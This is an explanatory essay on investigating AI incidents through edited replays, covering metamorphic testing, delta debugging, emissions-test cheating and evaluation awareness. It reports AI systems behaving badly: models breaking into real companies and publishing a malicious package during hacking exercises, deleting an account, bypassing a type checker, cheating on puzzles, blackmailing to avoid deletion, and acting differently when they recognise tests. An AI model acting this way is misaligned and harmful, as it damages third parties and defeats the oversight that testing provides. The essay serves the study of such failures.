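In ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 2.3 different sequences of actions on average, GPT-5 followed 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro followed 3.2 and Llama followed 4.2. An investigator who changed the question and saw a new sequence of actions would have learned very little, because repeating the original question often produced a new sequence too.

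Models were right more often when they behaved consistently. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% when the model followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% when it followed four or more. Part of this gap arose because hard questions caused both inconsistency and mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association remained fairly strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and vanished for Claude.

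Agents were sometimes wrong even when they behaved very consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two sequences and its most common answer was marked wrong. Some of these answers were correct but were marked wrong because the automatic scoring did not match "Pasek and Paul" with "Pasek & Paul". Most of the consistent mistakes that Mehta checked on hard questions were real. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because repetition does not correct a mistake that an agent makes nearly every time.

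Mehta could treat the runs as independent because each started fresh and the tools kept no record of earlier runs. The calculations in this section also assume independence. Replays of an incident can easily break this assumption if they share a mailbox or database. If the agent deletes all the records in the first replay and nobody restores them, it cannot delete them in the second.

*ReliabilityBench* adds metamorphic relations to repeated runs. It gave agents 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checked whether each task ended in the required state. Its edits to the requests ranged from synonyms and different date formats to paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The benchmark also made tools fail at random in half of the runs. The main experiment ran each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 480 times. Both models are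 now outdated.

Gemini completed its task in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest edits tested. GPT-4o's rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, so Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19. If the runs were independent, chance would very rarely produce a difference this large.

But the runs were not independent, because each group of 160 was the same 20 tasks run eight times. Two agent designs each ran every task only twice with tool failures and twice without. If the edits had made just two tasks impossible, that alone could account for Gemini's 14 additional failures. The results are good evidence that the edits caused trouble on these tasks, but weaker evidence that rewording makes agents less reliable in general.

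## From test results to a stable tendency

Metamorphic testing normally starts with an input the system seems to handle correctly, and the tester looks for a violation. An incident investigator starts with the failure and wants to know how far it extends, for example whether the Replit agent would also have deleted the database if the user had phrased the request differently or pointed out that the records were live.

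In an incident investigation, invariance can be a bad result. A sentiment system passes an invariance test if it gives the same label after the tester changes "San Jose" to "Denver". An agent that deletes the database under every name and phrasing is just as consistent, but this is a worse finding than if the deletions had stopped when the wording changed, because an accident of wording can no longer explain them.

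Directional tests keep their ordinary meaning. A warning that the database holds live records is a good reason not to delete it, so adding one should make deletions rarer. If it doesn't, the agent has failed the test.

### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation gives a precise way to describe what such tests are meant to find. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that a relationship is causal if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions that change the supposed cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one, so the barometer does not cause storms. A causal relationship need not hold under every intervention. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and this relationship is causal even though it fails when the weight is heavy enough to ruin the spring.

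An intervention in Woodward's sense affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Adding a warning to a prompt meets this standard only if any change in the outcome comes from the warning's content, and not from the extra length or a hint that somebody is watching.

The earlier definition of a tendency compared sessions with a hazard *H* and sessions without it. To say that the tendency is stable, an investigator also has to consider the background *b*, which includes the wording, the names and the task:

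$$\tau_M(b) = \Pr[h \mid do(H),\, b] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H),\, b]$$

The tendency is stable across a class of backgrounds if $\tau_M(b)$ is well above zero for nearly every background $b$ in the class. Showing this requires evidence both that removing the hazard reduces the harm and that most of this reduction remains when the background changes. The agent does not have to cause harm every time, or at all outside the stated class.

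Showing that a model has a stable tendency also doesn't establish its motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, lists ten cases in which researchers later found a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Closer investigation suggested that the model had treated the planted material as an attempt to manipulate it. A model can have a stable tendency to do this whatever the explanation, but the explanation affects what its developer should fix. *Model Incrimination* tries to establish motives by reading a model's reasoning to form hypotheses and then testing them, mainly by editing the environment. Since nobody can check the true motive directly, it relies on independent experiments that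 support the same conclusion.

### From replays to a tendency

Suppose an agent causes the same harm at a steady rate in many edited replays. To conclude that the agent has a tendency to cause this harm in real use, an investigator has to accept five premises, each open to an objection.

1. *The replay restores the conditions that mattered.* The log may not contain them. The essay on warning shots recommends keeping at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, but an agent may also have used live websites that have since changed. A language model can stand in for those websites, though its replies may differ from theirs. A replay that starts halfway through a run has the opposite problem. It includes everything the agent had already done, and the agent may simply continue in the same direction.
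2. *Each edit changes what the investigator thinks it changes.* As well as unintended changes of meaning, the essay warns about edits that remove only part of a cause and about causes that back each other up. If both the prompt and an email from the manager mention a deadline, deleting either one may have no effect. The investigator may then wrongly conclude that the deadline didn't matter.
3. *The situations tested represent the class of interest.* Edited versions of one incident share most of its features, such as the tools and the kind of task. Fifty versions of a hacking exercise reveal little about office work. Incidents are also a selected sample, since people investigate runs that went badly, and the same setup may usually produce harmless ones.
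4. *The behaviour measured is the same behaviour.* An automatic grader told to count "unauthorised access" may count an agent that opens a public web page along with one that deletes an account. The total can then stay constant while the serious harm disappears.
5. *The system does not act differently because it is being tested.* A model that recognises a replay may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nothing it does has consequences.

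These objections imply errors in different directions. A missing condition usually makes the harm look rarer than it was, while starting from a transcript full of harmful actions can make it look more common. So an investigator who doubts several premises can't treat the measured rate as either a minimum or a maximum.

### Four patterns of results

The table shows hypothetical deletion rates for an agent that once deleted a database. The irrelevant edits change names and phrasing, and the good reason not to delete is a clear notice that the database is live.

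| Result | Original conditions | Irrelevant edits | Good reason added | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists, but stops for a good reason | 40% | 35% to 45% | 1% | A stable tendency that depends on the reason being absent |
| Persists under both | 40% | 35% to 45% | 38% | A stable tendency that this reason does not prevent |
| Changes with the wording | 40% | 0% to 90% | Varies | A behaviour that depends on details of the prompt |
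| Never recurs | 0% | 0% | 0% | Very little without further evidence |

When the harm persists through irrelevant edits but stops after the notice, the agent's tendency is conditional. The agent reliably deletes databases when nobody gives it notice, just as sugar reliably dissolves in water but stays solid in a dry bowl. The tendency is real, although people sometimes attribute the harm only to a gap in the instructions. Suppose an agent deletes the database in half of its runs without a notice and in none with one. If nine workplaces in ten provide a notice, the overall rate is 5%, which describes neither group of workplaces.

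The essay on warning shots contains two likely examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles, and changes to the prompt hardly helped, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. Kimi K2 Thinking had to save work in a code library that was already full of errors, so it was blocked by a type checker, a program that finds certain kinds of coding error. The model bypassed the checker against its instructions in 13% of runs, and did so less and less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors. A gradual response is stronger evidence than the result of a single edit, because an accidental side effect is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

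A notice might also work only because any sentence in that position would interrupt the agent, so the investigator should try a neutral sentence of similar length.

When the agent still causes the harm despite the notice, the worrying explanation is that it does not respond to a reason that should have stopped it. It may also have missed the notice in a long prompt, or the notice may have been too vague. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator needs evidence that the notice had some effect, for example that the agent mentioned it in its reasoning before deleting the database anyway.

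An incident can reflect a stable but narrow tendency even when the result changes with the wording. Suppose users phrase a request in five equally common ways, and the agent deletes the database every time under one of them and never under the others. One user in five then loses the database. The investigator's next step is to find out what the dangerous phrasing has in common with others that users might choose.

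A failure to reproduce the harm is weak evidence that the tendency doesn't exist. The harm may be too rare to appear in the number of runs the investigator can afford, but a missing condition is a more stubborn problem. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the agent has a tendency or has none. If it has one, it causes harm in 20% of runs under the right conditions, and there is a 60% chance that the replay has restored them. Without those conditions, or without a tendency, it never causes harm. After 20 harmless replays, the probability of a tendency is still

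$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8^{20} + 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.8^{20} + 0.4 + 1} \approx 0.29$$

A million harmless replays would also leave it at about 0.29, because repetition cannot show whether the reconstruction is right. The essay on warning shots recommends assuming that a failed prediction reflects a badly built experiment unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have detected the effect. One such reason is a positive control, in which the same setup produces a known effect.

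### Delta debugging

Investigators who can reproduce a failure usually want to know which parts of the input are needed to trigger it. A long prompt may contain dozens of sentences, and just 30 sentences can be combined in more than a billion ways, too many to test.

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, described delta debugging, an efficient way to search for a smaller input that still fails. The computer divides the failing input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed. If a smaller version still fails, the computer continues from there. If none does, it divides the input into smaller parts and tries again. It stops when removing any one of the remaining elements would make the failure disappear. Programmers call this result 1-minimal, though a different, shorter failing input may still exist.

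One of their cases was an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser. The browser still crashed on 448 of the lines, and then on 224. Only one half of those 224 still crashed it, and the search continued until a single line was left. In another case, the browser had crashed after 95 user actions, and three of them were enough to crash it. The case study took 139 automated test runs and 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

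The method works on prompts too. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to shorten the sets of worked examples in prompts. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the fragments, such as "create misleading and convincing hoaxes", that make a model refuse harmless requests.

For an incident, suppose that a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a login page, and that the agent's standing instructions are:

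1. Explain your changes in plain English.
2. Do not change customer records without permission.
3. Keep functions short.
4. Run all the tests before you finish.
5. The client is waiting for this tonight.
6. Use British spelling.
7. Tests connect to the database in the settings file.
8. Do not add new libraries.

The settings file points to the live database, and running the tests erases it. Assume for now that the agent is deterministic and erases the records whenever instructions 4 and 7 are both present. Neither half of the list causes the deletion, and no pair of neighbouring instructions does, because none of these contains both 4 and 7. The deletion still happens after the investigator removes 1 and 2, and then 5 and 6 as well. Removing 3 and then 8 leaves only 4 and 7, and the deletion needs both. The search takes 15 shortened prompts, whereas testing every non-empty combination of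 instructions would take 255.

The result identifies the hazard, but it can mislead someone who wants to judge the agent. Instruction 2, which prohibited the change, was removed in the first successful cut because the agent deletes the records with or without it. Anyone who read only the shortened prompt would think nobody had told the agent to leave the records alone. In the original incident, the agent ignored an explicit prohibition, which is worse.

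The search also relies on the assumption that a failing input will keep failing when something is added to it. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, explain that delta debugging relies on this assumption and that it is not always true. For example, adding a sentence to a prompt may give the agent a reason to stop. The investigator has therefore found two instructions that are enough to cause the deletion in this prompt, but still has to test which additions would prevent it.

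Suppose the agent deletes the records in only 30% of runs when both instructions are present. The search described above depends on four shortened prompts that still cause the deletion. If the investigator runs each prompt once, the chance of seeing the deletion all four times is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8%, so the search will usually keep instructions that aren't necessary for the failure. It can also discard one that matters. If removing the deadline cuts the deletion rate from 30% to 10%, a single run without it still has a 10% chance of showing the deletion, in which case the search will drop the deadline.

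*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to machines that behave differently from run to run. Valle and colleagues studied software that assigns lifts to passengers and a small wheeled robot that follows a track. Their basic version groups the original failures by type, runs each shortened input 30 times, and checks whether the same type of failure occurs about as often and with similar characteristics. They look at the size of any difference as well as its statistical significance, since a large difference may not be significant with so few runs. At 30 runs each, the 15 shortened prompts in the example would take 450 runs. Valle and colleagues also developed two faster versions because repeated simulation takes so much computation.

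The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, since the search had removed parts that added random variation. This helps engineers find bugs, but in an incident investigation, the harm rate under a shortened prompt may be higher than the rate under the conditions people actually face.

There is also no natural cut-off for whether a shortened prompt "still fails". The essay on warning shots cites a study by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a scenario where it faced deletion. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when the prompt no longer told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. Someone who checks only whether blackmail still occurs would discard that instruction as unnecessary, although it accounted for most of the blackmail.

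### Anthropic's three incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that show how much edited replays can change an explanation. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise that required breaking into a fictional company's system to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. None of the prompts set limits on where the model could search.

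Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target, downloaded data about its users and deleted an account. The third, an unreleased research model, lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

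Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed most of this to the models' mistaken belief that the systems they found belonged to the exercise. The company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

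The explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 very well because, according to the same account, the model recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two likely failures of the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and said that researchers were replaying the incidents with targeted changes.

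In the full assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on the models' own accounts. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also reported a fourth incident, which it had not yet studied as closely.

Much of the evidence came from edited replays, in which the researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen or written, and let it continue. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of the tested model's actions. Language models also did most of the grading.

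| Model | Change to the transcript | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% took actions outside the exercise | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record for a long-established business | 69% continued to access the real company's site | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 69% | 23%, almost all of them only reading data |
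| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Company's identifying details made to look fake | 5.5% stopped the attack | 0% |
| Research model | Statement that the target was real, placed in its reasoning | 5.5% stopped the attack | 100% |

In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without added signs of a real internet and 88% of runs with them, but its actions stayed the same. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation for the harmful actions, since evidence against the belief should have reduced them.

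When the researchers added a more explicit line, stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The tendency therefore depended on the lack of a very clear notice. This could mean that the first explanation was partly right, and that the model would have stopped if it had been sure. On that reading, it was still willing to attack what might be a real system until somebody removed all doubt, which is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness.

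Opus 4.7 responded to a different reason, and its attacks fell sharply when it had evidence that it lacked permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. An investigator who had tested only realism would have concluded that the model ignored good reasons in general.

A single run is a poor guide to a model's tendency, whether its outcome is good or bad. The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July but turned out to be unusual. When the researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, 57% of runs would still be going after 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent,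 and if they aren't, some runs might never stop.

Even a neutral sentence in the research model's reasoning raised the rate of stopping to 14%, so some of a statement's effect may come from the interruption. The content also mattered, since the rate was 0% when the statements called the internet simulated and 100% when they called the target real.

Other evidence for biased reasoning came from unedited material. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is imperfect because nobody asked the model this question during the incident, but the gap is large. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and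 considered those results only weakly suggestive.

An important limitation of the replays is that they started partway through the transcripts, after Mythos 5 had already left its test environment, so the measured rates do not show how often a model would leave in the first place. The researchers also found that the model's own recent activity affected what it did next. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since.

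Test results also depend heavily on which transcript the model continues. When Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5, continue the transcripts from both incidents, it declined to take the next harmful step in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident but in almost no replays of the research model's incident. Testing on only one of the incidents would have given a misleading picture of Opus 5.

To study whole runs, the researchers built similar exercises in a simulated environment, with an automated system that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside company's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31%, and another newer model, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. These runs avoid the problem of starting from a harmful transcript, but in every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning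 described the situation as at least partly fake, which this time was true.

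## Systems that can tell they are being tested

Metamorphic testing relies on an assumption that testers rarely state, which is that the system under test behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. For most programs this is safe. A sine program does the same calculation for a tester as for an engineer designing a bridge. If *x* is an input and *b* a behaviour, the assumption is that for every *x*

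$$\Pr[b \mid x, \text{test}] = \Pr[b \mid x, \text{use}]$$

Behaving the same in testing and in real use is itself an invariance relation, in which the edit is the move from testing to real use. A tester normally sees only how the system behaves during testing, so a system can satisfy every other relation the tester tries and still behave differently when the testing stops.

AI models may behave differently in tests than in use, for two reasons. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better in a safety test than it would in use. The other is simulation awareness, a model's recognition that its surroundings or tool results are simulated. It may then behave worse because, for example, deleting a fake database would harm nobody. A harm rate measured in replays can therefore be too low or too high.

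### Volkswagen and software doping

Carmakers had already broken the assumption deliberately. In Europe's official emissions test, the New European Driving Cycle, a driver followed a 1,180-second sequence of speeds while the car's wheels turned on rollers. The rules also fixed the temperature and other conditions, so software could easily recognise the test. From autumn 2015, it emerged that millions of diesel cars, most famously Volkswagen's, cleaned their exhaust properly during the test but much less well on the road.

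D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, call this software doping. A manufacturer dopes a program by hiding a function in it that benefits somebody at the expense of the user or of society. Their simplest example is a printer that rejects other companies' ink cartridges even though they would work. A clean printer *S* gives the same result with any two compatible cartridges *p* and *p′*, for every standard document *i*:

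$$S(p)(i) = S(p')(i)$$

This definition is too weak for cars because it covers only standard inputs. If the standard input is the official test, a car that behaves well during the test and nowhere else counts as clean. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a stricter definition, which also covers inputs close to the standard ones. For a program with one output per input, it requires that for every standard input *i* and any other input *i′*

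$$d_{\text{in}}(i,i') \le \kappa_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{out}}(S(i),S(i')) \le \kappa_o$$

One *d* measures how far apart two inputs are, and the other measures how far apart their outputs are. The two κs are tolerances that somebody has to choose. A program is robustly clean if, whenever two inputs differ by no more than κ<sub>i</sub>, their outputs differ by no more than κ<sub>o</sub>.

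The paper illustrates the definition with a toy engine whose throttle goes up to 2, while the official test covers settings only up to 1. An honest controller emits *x*/2 units of pollution at setting *x*. A doped controller emits the same amount up to setting 1, but *x*²/2 above it. Both emit 0.5 at setting 1, but at setting 2 the honest controller emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. With an output tolerance of 1, the honest controller passes because its emissions never vary by more than 1. The doped controller fails because its emissions rise by 1.5 between settings 1 and 2.

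Robust cleanness is a metamorphic relation whose source input lies inside the official test and whose follow-up input can lie just outside it. Testers don't need to know the correct amount of pollution for the second drive, only that it should be close to the amount from the first. The relation also doesn't test for intent. D'Argenio and colleagues mention a software update that disabled iPhones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake. A test of behaviour would have given the same result whether or not it was deliberate.

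### Emissions tests on a Nissan van

In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) applied the definition to a real van, a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. They allowed speeds to differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h, and nitrogen oxide emissions to differ by up to 180 mg/km. The emissions tolerance is generous because the van emitted 180 mg/km on the official cycle, so it could double its emissions without failing.

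The first variation made the driver accelerate harder at four points, and emissions rose only to 204 mg/km. The second added a gentle wave to the planned speed, which stayed within 5 km/h of the official cycle. Emissions rose to 584 mg/km, more than three times the original figure. The van emitted slightly less carbon dioxide than before, which suggests that the increase did not come from burning more fuel.

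*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) describes further tests done in November 2020 with the same model of van. The researchers drove each cycle twice.

| Cycle | Nitrogen oxides, first drive (mg/km) | Nitrogen oxides, second drive (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 182 (average of both drives) | |
| Some segments in a different order | 392 | 316 |
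| Official cycle driven twice in a row, first half | 229 | 207 |
| Official cycle driven twice in a row, second half | 382 | 408 |
| Official cycle with a wave added | 483 | 632 |

The repeated cycle is the strongest evidence. Exhaust cleaning generally works better with a hot engine, so the second half should have been cleaner than the first, but it was much dirtier. The researchers found no physical explanation and note that a timer set to 1,180 seconds would be enough to produce this pattern. The wave is weaker evidence because frequent acceleration can itself raise emissions, though the researchers think the increase is too large for this to explain.

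The number of violations among the six altered drives depended on how closely the driver had to follow the plan. With no allowance for timing, three drives were violations, and two others were excluded because the driver had strayed more than 15 km/h from the intended speed. When the researchers allowed two seconds of leeway, those two drives were included, and both were violations. Only the second drive with reordered segments stayed within the emissions tolerance.

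A violation is strong evidence that the van's behaviour depends on the official cycle, but a pass proves much less. Biewer and colleagues prove that a robustly clean system passes all their tests, and explain that a system can pass them all without being robustly clean. The tester also has to choose drives that reveal the problem. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) automates the search for such drives, but this takes several hundred attempts, too many for a human driver, so the search runs on a model of the car's emissions. The paper leaves driving the resulting cycles in a real car to future work.

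All the drives in the table also took place on rollers. If the van's software had recognised the rollers instead of the speeds, it could have kept emissions low in every drive. Changing the speeds would then have made no difference, and the van would have passed.

### How well models recognise tests

A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use from its training data, without any developer intending it, whereas somebody had to write the code that recognised the emissions test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found signs of this inside all six open-weight models it examined. The study used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. At the best point in each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two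 models with published checkpoints from different stages of training, the distinction was already present before developers had trained them to follow instructions.

Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so the probe may partly have detected those differences. More direct evidence comes from asking models. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave frontier models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did far better than chance. They could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety.

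A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have considered during the task that it was being tested. Developers therefore also count how often models mention being tested in their reasoning, but this can miss models that recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions, however, fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who saw only those figures would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

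Reading a model's internal activity might solve this problem, but researchers first need to know which tests the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of internal measurement, and none reliably predicted the sign.

However, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam, but only 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 0.2% of runs in a simulated workplace where an agent has a chance to cause harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the detectors can fail even on obvious tests, but it provides little evidence about long agent runs.

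Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### How awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, because a model can recognise a test without doing either of the others.

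Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that a model's refusal rate varied with the kind of test mentioned in its reasoning. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often prompted suspicion of a test, and collected 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety.

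The most harmful requests may also look most like safety tests, so these figures do not prove that the suspicion caused the refusals. A comparison within the same requests partly deals with this problem. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it mentioned a test of ability, compared with 25.2% when it mentioned a test of safety. A model already likely to refuse might still be more likely to mention a safety test, so the researchers also inserted sentences about being tested into its reasoning. In their main comparison, changing the type of test mentioned shifted compliance by 21.9 percentage points. This supports the claim that such thoughts affect behaviour, but the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which type of test increased compliance.

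Other experiments have produced mixed results. In studies reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often some models acted covertly, but had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Altering the internal activity associated with awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. An investigator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a harm rate measured in a test.

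Anthropic's simulated versions of its hacking incidents provide the clearest evidence that believing it is in a simulation can make a model behave worse. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, reached such conclusions less often and were less likely to do severe harm when they did reach them.

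The replays in the previous section showed that a model's statements that its surroundings are fake can affect its actions, at least for Anthropic's research model. In other cases, such a statement may only be a justification for something the model was going to do anyway.

Training may have encouraged this kind of reasoning, though Anthropic did not find a definite cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. The cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible.

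A model's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of whether it thinks it is being watched, though it does not show that the model's actions would change too.

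### Making the appearance of a test one of the edits

If a system's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, an investigator can vary that awareness like any other feature of the incident. The investigator would make some replays look more like a test than the original and others less, then compare the harm rates.

*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values bias their answers, used a simple version of this method. The researchers began each prompt with a note stating that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. They reasoned that the note would not change the behaviour of a model that had already silently assumed this. From the results, they concluded that hidden awareness of being tested was unlikely to explain the bias.

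The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. If a model half-suspects a test, the note could still change its behaviour by removing the remaining doubt. The note might also make the model more careful by drawing attention to its conduct. If a note like this has no effect, the model may already have been certain it was being tested, or its behaviour may not depend on whether it thinks it is being tested.

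Making a replay look less like a test is more informative, because it moves the replay closer to real use. The investigator needs to measure whether the edit changed the model's recognition of the test as well as its behaviour:

| Recognition of the test | Harm rate | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The original replay made the model look safer than it is in use |
| Falls | Falls | The original replay made the model look more dangerous than it is in use |
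| Falls | Stays the same | The behaviour does not depend on recognition, at least over the range tested |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Nothing about how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test |

In the best case, the investigator can estimate how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose the model recognises a replay with probability *q*, and causes harm at rate *r<sub>t</sub>* when it does and *r<sub>u</sub>* when it does not. The measured rate is

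$$r = q\,r_t + (1-q)\,r_u$$

If a test with 80% recognition gives a harm rate of 12%, and a more realistic version with 40% recognition gives 26%, the two equations yield a harm rate of 5% when the model recognises the test (*r<sub>t</sub>*) and 40% when it does not (*r<sub>u</sub>*). The second rate is eight times the first, and higher than the overall rate in either version.

This fails if every version still looks like a test. Suppose the same model recognises the original replay 99% of the time and the most realistic version 95% of the time. The harm rates are then 5.35% and 6.75%, and the investigator would need about 4,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model recognises every version every time, the harm rate is 5% in all of them, and more runs would not reveal the 40% rate that occurs when it does not recognise the test. Changing names,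 phrasing and deadlines would not help either, because the model would still recognise each version as a test and so pass every invariance test.

The calculation also needs a reliable value for *q*, and the available measures disagree, as they did for Opus 4.6. Asking the model during a replay whether it is being tested is risky because the question suggests a test. The investigator could compare only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, but in some of those it may have recognized the test without saying so.

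Tests can be made more realistic, though so far only in part. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 worked as coding agents at an AI company. To find out how the models recognised the tests, the researchers took tasks from their own everyday use of a coding agent and ran them in the simulation. The models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But when asked, they could still tell the misalignment tests from ordinary work, so they were recognising the tests by the tasks themselves.

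AISI found no sabotage of safety research in any of the three models, but this is weaker evidence because the models could recognise those tasks as tests. AISI later tested newer models and again found no unprompted sabotage, but it named increasing evaluation awareness as a limitation.

Researchers have also tried editing the model instead of the replay. In a technique called steering, they add a pattern to the model's internal activity to make it act as if it were in real use. This avoids the need for a perfectly realistic environment, but it too can change more than intended. Zhuang and Aranguri cite evidence that the patterns used to suppress awareness of being tested overlap with those representing what the user intends, and that unrelated patterns can work just as well. They also warn that steering can reduce mentions of tests overall without reducing suspicion of a safety test, which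 was the kind most strongly associated with refusal. Strong steering can also break a model, as in experiments by Heidari and colleagues, where it sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

How much reason a replay should give the agent to suspect a test depends on where the incident happened. The Replit agent was doing real work, so a faithful replay should give it no more reason for suspicion than the original job did. The AISI result is encouraging here, because models could not reliably tell they were being tested when tasks taken from real use were run in simulated surroundings. Anthropic's incidents happened during declared hacking exercises, so suspicion was part of the original conditions. A replay without it would show how the model might behave in ordinary work, but not how often the same exercise would lead to the same harm. An investigator who wants to answer both questions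 needs two sets of replays.

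## An incident replayed with edits: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 investigation

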